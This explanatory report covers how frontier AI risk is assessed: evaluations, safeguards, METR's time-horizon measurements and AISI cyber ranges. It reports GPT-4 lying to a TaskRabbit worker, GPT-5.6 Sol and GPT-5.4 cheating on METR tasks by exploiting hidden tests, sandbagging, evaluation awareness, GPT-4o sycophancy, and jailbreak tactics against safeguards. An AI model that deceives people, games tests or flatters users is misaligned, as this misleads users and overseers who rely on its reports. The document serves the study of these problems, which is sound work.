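# How the risks of advanced AI systems are assessed, and by whom

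## What a technical risk assessment of an AI system involves

A technical risk assessment of an AI system is an estimate of how likely the system is to cause serious harm, and how large the harm would be, based on evidence about the system, its safeguards and its use. The systems assessed are mostly general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write software, answer biology questions or carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to add. Governments and outside researchers also do their own assessments, partly to check the developers' work.

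The field takes its definition of risk from safety engineering. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies that definition to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the goal of risk assessment in nearly the same words. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

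Capability is what a system can do, which is different from the risk it poses. A system's ability to write attack software leads to harm only if somebody uses it for that purpose, the protections fail and the target is vulnerable. Developers mostly measure capability, and much of the difficulty of the field lies in inferring risk from those measurements.

### The chain of an assessment

A full assessment has seven parts: a threat model, a capability evaluation, a propensity evaluation, a test of the safeguards, an estimate of exposure and harm, a decision against a threshold, and monitoring after release. Teams often move back and forth between these parts instead of completing them in order. Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and wants to know how dangerous the model is.

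The work starts with a threat model, a stated path from an AI system to a harm that names the actor, the steps and the damage. For the flaw-finding model it might run as follows. A criminal group of moderate skill gets access to the model and uses it to find an unknown flaw in accounting software that small firms rely on. The group turns the flaw into a working attack program (an exploit), breaks in before the vendor has sent out a repair, encrypts the firms' files and demands a ransom. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which AI reduces both the expertise and the time that each step takes, so that attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. Another threat model for the same system has no criminal in it. A customer asks an AI agent, meaning a model that plans and acts on a computer by itself, to test one company's network, and the agent attacks a neighbouring company's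 network as well. (In ordinary computer security "threat modelling" means listing the threats *to* a system. AI developers usually mean the threats that the system poses to everyone else.)

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when the testers push it to do its best. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. The one that takes the least effort is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests for the particular skill that experts believe holds attackers back, which in the ransomware case might be turning a known flaw into a reliable exploit. In a threat simulation, the testers stage a long stretch of the attack,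 here against a mock network, with some participants using the model and others working without it. The difference between the groups is the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the next best help, such as internet search.

All of these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out a system's full ability. Testers have often given models fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users would have, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A low score can also mean that the model refused the task or deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging"), and the Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to check for both. Some testers use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Even so, the worst behaviour a tester finds is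 only a lower bound on the worst the system can do, as Casper and Mindermann point out, so failing to find a dangerous ability is fairly weak evidence that it is absent.

A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. This matters a great deal for the agent that strays onto another company's machines, but little for the ransomware gang, because there the bad intentions come from the people using the system. Testers could give the agent a narrow assignment, leave a neighbouring system unlocked and count how often the agent enters it. However, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can change its behaviour. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model frequently mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo therefore concluded that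 its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and goals match what its makers intend.

Safeguards are the measures that limit harm: refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, access limits, and security against theft of the model. Testers attack them as a criminal would. With the flaw-finding model, they might pose as students with homework or split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, then record what share of attempts gets through and how much skill it takes. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. Casper and Mindermann cite this result, as do Ziosi and colleagues. Without the number of failed attempts and the effort involved, the count does not show how much a safeguard slows down a real attacker, but it does mean that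 assessors have to estimate how often attacks get through and cannot assume that none do. If a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, users can remove the safeguards relatively easily.

The assessors can estimate exposure and harm only at this point: how many people would try the attack, how many would succeed because of the model, and how much harm each success would do. A risk model is a threat model with probabilities and sizes of harm attached to its steps. The figures below are invented to show how the parts combine. Model A is much better at finding flaws than Model B, but its developer offers it only to vetted security teams, while Model B's weights are free to download.

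| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in a standard test | 80% | 20% |
| Criminal attempts with the model per year | 2 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 100% |
| Added chance that such an attempt ends in a break-in | 40 points | 5 points |
| Loss per break-in | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected added loss per year | $40,000 | $25 million |

The last row is the product of the rows above it, excluding the test score. Model A scores four times as high as B but has less than a six-hundredth of the risk. That low figure depends on A's weights not being stolen. If thieves took them and A then circulated as freely as B, its expected loss would be $200 million a year. A one percent annual chance of such a theft therefore adds about $2 million to A's expected annual loss, fifty times the figure in the table. A threat model that omitted theft would miss nearly all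 of A's risk, even if testers measured everything else carefully.

The table also leaves out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same ability to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how fast software vendors can write and distribute repairs, which no test of the model alone can measure.

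The sums in the table are marginal risk, the difference from a baseline, here a world without the model. Traditional safety engineering uses inherent risk, which exists before any protections, and residual risk, which remains after them. AI developers increasingly prefer marginal risk, but they choose different baselines, such as human performance, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, where if each company compares its new model with the last one on the market, every increase may look small while the total risk keeps growing.

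The developer then compares the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. In aviation and nuclear power, such limits are probabilities. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. In the invented case, a threshold based only on the test score would rank the two models in the wrong order, leading to strict measures for A and possibly none for B. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds more generally for using capability as a proxy for risk and leaving out context such as the threat landscape.

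Capability thresholds are still reasonable, because a team can measure a model's abilities before release, while any estimate of how many criminals will try to use it is close to a guess. Casper and Mindermann describe the underlying dilemma, which they take from the International AI Safety Report. Early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence of a risk can mean neglecting it. A capability threshold favours acting early, although this sometimes means taking precautions with a model that didn't need them.

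Two kinds of document set out the reasoning behind a decision. A risk report is a developer's published account of the risks of its models and the evidence for its judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A sound safety case for Model A's use by vetted security teams would not cover the same model on the open internet, and no safety case can rule out a hazard that nobody thought of. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies with well-understood hazards, and Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether they suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

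Monitoring after release gives assessors their first chance to compare their predictions with what happens. They can use records of where companies have integrated the model, data on what users do with it, and incident reports. For the flaw-finder, the developer would watch for accounts probing software they have no legitimate reason to test, and would check whether ransom demands against small firms had risen. Less obvious sources can also be useful. Researchers who reviewed posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum found sharp rises in talk of emotional dependence on the chatbot nearly six months before journalists reported it. Monitoring should arguably start before release, since developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about this internal use.

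### The immature links

Capability evaluation is the most widely practised part of a technical risk assessment. Almost every developer does it, though with greatly varying rigour. Casper and Mindermann describe AI auditing as immature and the science of measuring capabilities and propensities as not fully mature, and they state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. As a result, several developers have announced that they could not exclude dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their models. Such a finding is a reason for caution, but it does not provide the probability that a risk model needs.

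Tests can also miss harms that nobody was looking for. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch that its model GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, is also hard to test for. Casper and Mindermann call its assessment more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science. Researchers can test whether a model copies itself to another machine or resists being shut down, but each experiment gives evidence about only one component of the scenario, and there is no agreed way to combine the results into a probability for the whole.

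Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of a standard risk management process and classified the open problems by cause. The first group consists of problems on which researchers lack a consensus, including how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, how to infer real-world effects from those tests, how to build risk models that cover enough of the possible paths to harm, and how to determine how well safeguards work and how long they last. In the second group, the practice of AI companies fits badly with established risk management. For example, limits on acceptable risk may have no direct tie to harm, and a developer may judge its cyber and biological risks acceptable separately without having a rule for judging them together. The third group consists of practices that people broadly agree on but do not follow, or follow unevenly, such as planning for foreseeable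 misuse, applying thresholds consistently and securing the independence of outside assessors.

The classification is useful because different problems need different remedies. More research may well produce better tests of safeguards, but it won't make an assessor independent of the company that pays for the work. Ziosi and colleagues caution that an area with few listed problems may be poorly explored rather than healthy. The agreement between the two documents is also less independent than it appears, because they share several contributors, including Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and an author of the open-problems paper.

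### How outside testing began

Outside groups began assessing frontier models for dangerous abilities only recently. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center in 2021, and Beth Barnes joined from OpenAI the following year to start an evaluation team. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked the team to test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The tasks included a phishing attack, which tricks a particular person into giving up information such as a password. In the best-known episode, GPT-4, supervised by a researcher, hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision.

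OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, reported a preliminary finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. However, ARC tested only earlier versions, which were weaker than the model released to the public, and it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the tasks). OpenAI acknowledged that the released model had a longer context length, which let it work with more text at once, and was better at solving problems. It also acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions.

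In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, Barnes explained that the team did not think the systems of the time posed very large risks, but that this could change quickly and somebody should keep checking. In December 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published a fuller version of the method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, testing four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks related to what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. Ordinary benchmarks of the period consisted mainly of short, self-contained problems and gave little information about such behaviour. Also that December, the team left ARC and became a separate non-profit called METR.

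Governments began assessing AI risks at almost the same time. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and in November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, turned it into the first state institute for this work. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The United States created its own institute that month within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Japan followed in February 2024. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American institute, the government's testing centre within the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The government renamed it again in October 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

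### Who assesses now

Four kinds of organisation now do this work, and they differ in access, funding and authority. Developers have full access to their own models, pay for the tests themselves and decide what to release. Their weakness is a conflict of interest, because an unfavourable result costs them money.

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are publicly funded and depend largely on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models. The European Union's AI Office has more authority, since it can demand documents, carry out evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

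Independent non-profits and firms also get their access by agreement, and they can publish findings but cannot compel a company to act on them. Some take fees from the developers they assess. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, though it uses significant amounts of free model access from those companies.

Academic groups usually work on research grants and have the same access as any customer, through a public interface or downloadable weights. Their authority rests on their published results. Because a company can close the accounts they use for testing, some researchers have proposed legal protection for good-faith testing.

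Studies reviewed by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that outside assessors detect fewer risks when they can only send a model questions and read its answers than when they can examine its internal workings or training data. Developers reply, with some justification, that each additional person with this deeper access is a security problem. Testers also need to keep their exact questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Casper and Mindermann therefore favour a technical set-up that lets evaluators test a model without handling its parameters directly or revealing to the developer which tests they ran. They consider this feasible but find that few have built it.

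Access has nonetheless widened since ARC's tests of GPT-4. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which the staff of one non-profit examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information on how the companies used them. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and records.

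Assessors' independence is harder to arrange than their access to the system. In early audits of AI systems, the developer often chose and paid the assessor and defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Ziosi and colleagues collect proposed remedies, including pooled or public funding, lists of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The supply of assessors limits all of these remedies, because only a handful of organisations have the expertise and computing resources to test a frontier model rigorously. A regulator that wanted to rotate auditors would soon have to reuse the same ones.

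## How METR measures the length of task an AI agent can complete

METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC's evaluation team, produces the best-known measurement of what AI agents can do on their own. METR estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a January note, one of the method's main authors tried to correct the misreading that a two-hour horizon means an agent can work unattended for two hours (METR, 2026).

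### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the method. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from a few seconds to eight hours or more. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier. The tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the results without human judgment.

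METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agent. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If nobody tried the task, or too few people succeeded, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

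To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and read the results. Staff adjust this set-up using a small, separate group of tasks, then run the agent about six times on each task in the main suite. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

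P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Using logarithms to base 2 means that each doubling of length counts as one step. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms; multiplying its β by 0.693 gives the β used here.)

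On METR's first suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two lengths are log₂(289/27), or 3.42, doublings apart. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the slope β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. For an eight-hour task, log₂(289/480) is −0.73, so the chance of success is P = 1/(1 + exp(0.30)), or about 43%. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours still fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

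### What the fit leaves out

The curve measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes people, but an agent may do very well on one task and very badly on another of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance on the curve is an average over tasks like these, so it is a poor guide to how an agent will do on any particular one.

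METR's model also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a curve that could bend. It found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's model predicted held-out results better than METR's. The paper does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

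A third weakness is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the whole curve shallower. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

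The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR has little confidence in the exact size of the reduction.

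METR's published confidence intervals do not include this noise. METR produces them by bootstrapping, which means it randomly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its data many times, refits the curve each time and records the spread of the resulting horizons. The intervals show how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of error.

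### The results so far

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from that release.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
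| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5–66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. On the larger suite, the doubling time was the same for the full period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Some of that apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, since the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut that of one GPT-4 version by 57 percent, which makes the line between them steeper even though the models are the same.

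On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes and so made the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the January values for the newest models in the table are somewhat high. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from after the correction. Its interval, highlighted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), is so wide that Opus 4.6 could be about as capable as Opus 4.5 or many times more so.

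In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### When the model cheats

A different problem arose in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) found to cheat at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

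METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these three figures a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the cheating attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating.

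The discrepancy was smaller a few months earlier. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item by Smith marked as AI-generated, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the usual rule and 13 hours with exploits counted. If those numbers are right, the choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of a little over two for GPT-5.4 and more than twenty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

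### The ceiling of the suite

A test can measure a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that Time Horizon 1.1 was already nearly saturated. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the other 26 times are estimates. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the curve beyond that point is an extrapolation.

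Because the suite has so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's horizon a lot. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning optimisation problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on those tasks than its predecessor, as it also would if it had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the answers, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation, so METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

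Good long tasks are expensive to make, and each timed human attempt takes days of skilled labour. A METR author, replying to a critique in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was sensible in early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour.

METR has also tried a measure without a fixed longest task, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. For a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies largely on interviews with two contributors. Six AI models had horizons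 between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful gains.

METR published an updated time-horizon suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research and development. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, so they are third-hand and best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

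### From a long horizon to a risk

The time horizon matters for risk because many of the harms people fear from autonomous AI would require long projects. An AI agent would have to complete many steps that depend on one another to do AI research without people, or to copy itself to outside machines and keep itself running, an ability ARC tested in GPT-4. A short horizon is therefore fairly good evidence against such harms, provided the testers elicited the model's full ability. GPT-4 failed half of the tasks that take a person about four minutes, so it could not have escaped even if it had been inclined to.

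A long horizon is much weaker evidence that harm will happen, since it doesn't measure the model's propensities or its safeguards. A horizon measured at the task suite's ceiling can't provide reassurance either, because it is only a lower bound. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR reported no problematic changes from OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

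Many critics accept the measurements but object to what people infer from them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased, so the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. Part of his case rests on differences from real work that METR itself lists: the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes.

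METR concedes most of these criticisms. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The November update supports the critics on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models met the employee standard of Epoch AI, a research group, on its own work tasks.

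Records from inside AI companies indicate roughly how large the gap is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and on 35% of those needing four to eight. Applying METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week on the new suite. Some of that difference comes from how human time is measured, because OpenAI's researchers know their own code and need less time than a newcomer. At 80% success, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

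Kwa and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, which would delay the forecast by just under two years if the doubling time is seven months, or by about a year if it is four months.

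That reply works only if the gap between tests and real work stays about the same, and Naam contends that it is widening. OpenAI's figures are less clear-cut. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones, which the same rough calculation converts to a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Growth from March to October implies a doubling time of around five months, not drastically slower than METR's. At 80% success, however, Naam finds that the horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The evidence so far probably supports the view that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is growing.

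Another objection is that a 50% success rate is too low, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Claude Mythos Preview's is about four hours. METR has not published 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could decide the result. The curve in the Opus 4.5 example puts that model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which shows how fragile such an estimate would be. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are nearly parallel on its own task suite.

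In risk assessment, the success rate that matters depends on the threat model. A criminal who can try a hundred targets and loses little when an attempt fails would accept a success rate far below 50%, so the 50% horizon is too strict a test for that case. It is too lenient for an agent that has to complete ten tasks in a row without a detectable mistake. Such an agent would succeed about once in a thousand tries at 50% reliability per task, and about one time in nine at 80%.

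## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI models on simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether an AI agent can attack a company's computer network from start to finish without human help. This is closer to a single threat model than METR's tasks, which cover software work in general. AISI has measured models' hacking skills since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

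Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but an attack on a real company can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts days or weeks. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which it defines as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems.

### How "The Last Ones" works

"The Last Ones" is a range that simulates a company's network. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes the goal as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database and groups the steps into nine milestones. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in. AISI gives it standard security-testing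 tools and counts how many steps it completes.

The average number of steps is better than the number of completed runs for tracking progress among models that usually fail, because it gives partial credit. When no model could finish the range, a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for all of them, and AISI could not have seen any progress. But an attacker who gets halfway to the database still has no data, so the number of completed runs is closer to a measure of harm.

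In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the range's 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. Those three runs account for much of the difference between the two averages, since Mythos Preview's other seven runs averaged about 18 steps.

In May, AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

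### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs can show that a model is able to do something, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The exact 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the number of completed runs.

| Model | Completed runs | Success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
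| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

If a model's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in ten runs is

P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. For a result of three successes, the lower limit is the value of p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. This is 6.7%. The upper limit is the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 65.2%.

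The completion counts on this range are weak evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint is better than the older one. The newer checkpoint completed six runs and the older one three, out of twenty in total. If the two were equally able, a split of nine completions at least this uneven would still occur about 37% of the time. AISI also had evidence from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

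The two versions also confused outside observers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early benchmarks used a version of Mythos Preview about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected partners was much stronger. People who disagreed about the model were sometimes looking at results from different versions.

Even a success rate of 6.7% per run, the lower limit for three successes in ten, can be worrying if the attacker can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts at that rate give a 50% chance of at least one success, and at 30% they give a 97% chance. This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts and responds. That was a safe assumption in the simulation, but it would not be in a well-run company.

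### Elicitation in practice

A model's score on the range also depends on how AISI sets up the test, and the computing budget makes a large difference. AISI measures this budget in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and allows up to 100 million per run on the ranges. In the April tests, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

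AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons as METR does, but at 80% reliability. It keeps the limit fixed so that old and new models can be compared, although this understates what they can do. With the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. An assessor who saw only the first result might have concluded that the sixth task was too hard for the model to do reliably.

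In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks (the length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time) had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The token cap in the tests probably leads to an underestimate of the improvement from older to recent models, since recent models gain more from large token budgets. But the exact rate is uncertain, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few measurements of how long people take to complete them. The newest models also score nearly perfectly on these tasks, so the results can't show how quickly their success rate would fall on longer ones.

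A model's performance also depends on its tools and on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to them. In the data that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses, the model worked in a fairly simple loop of reasoning, running a command and reading the result. When the record of its work grew too long to read at once, the scaffold condensed it. A more elaborate scaffold might bring out more of the model's ability. AISI's December 2025 report found that better access to tools consistently improved models' performance on its cyber evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

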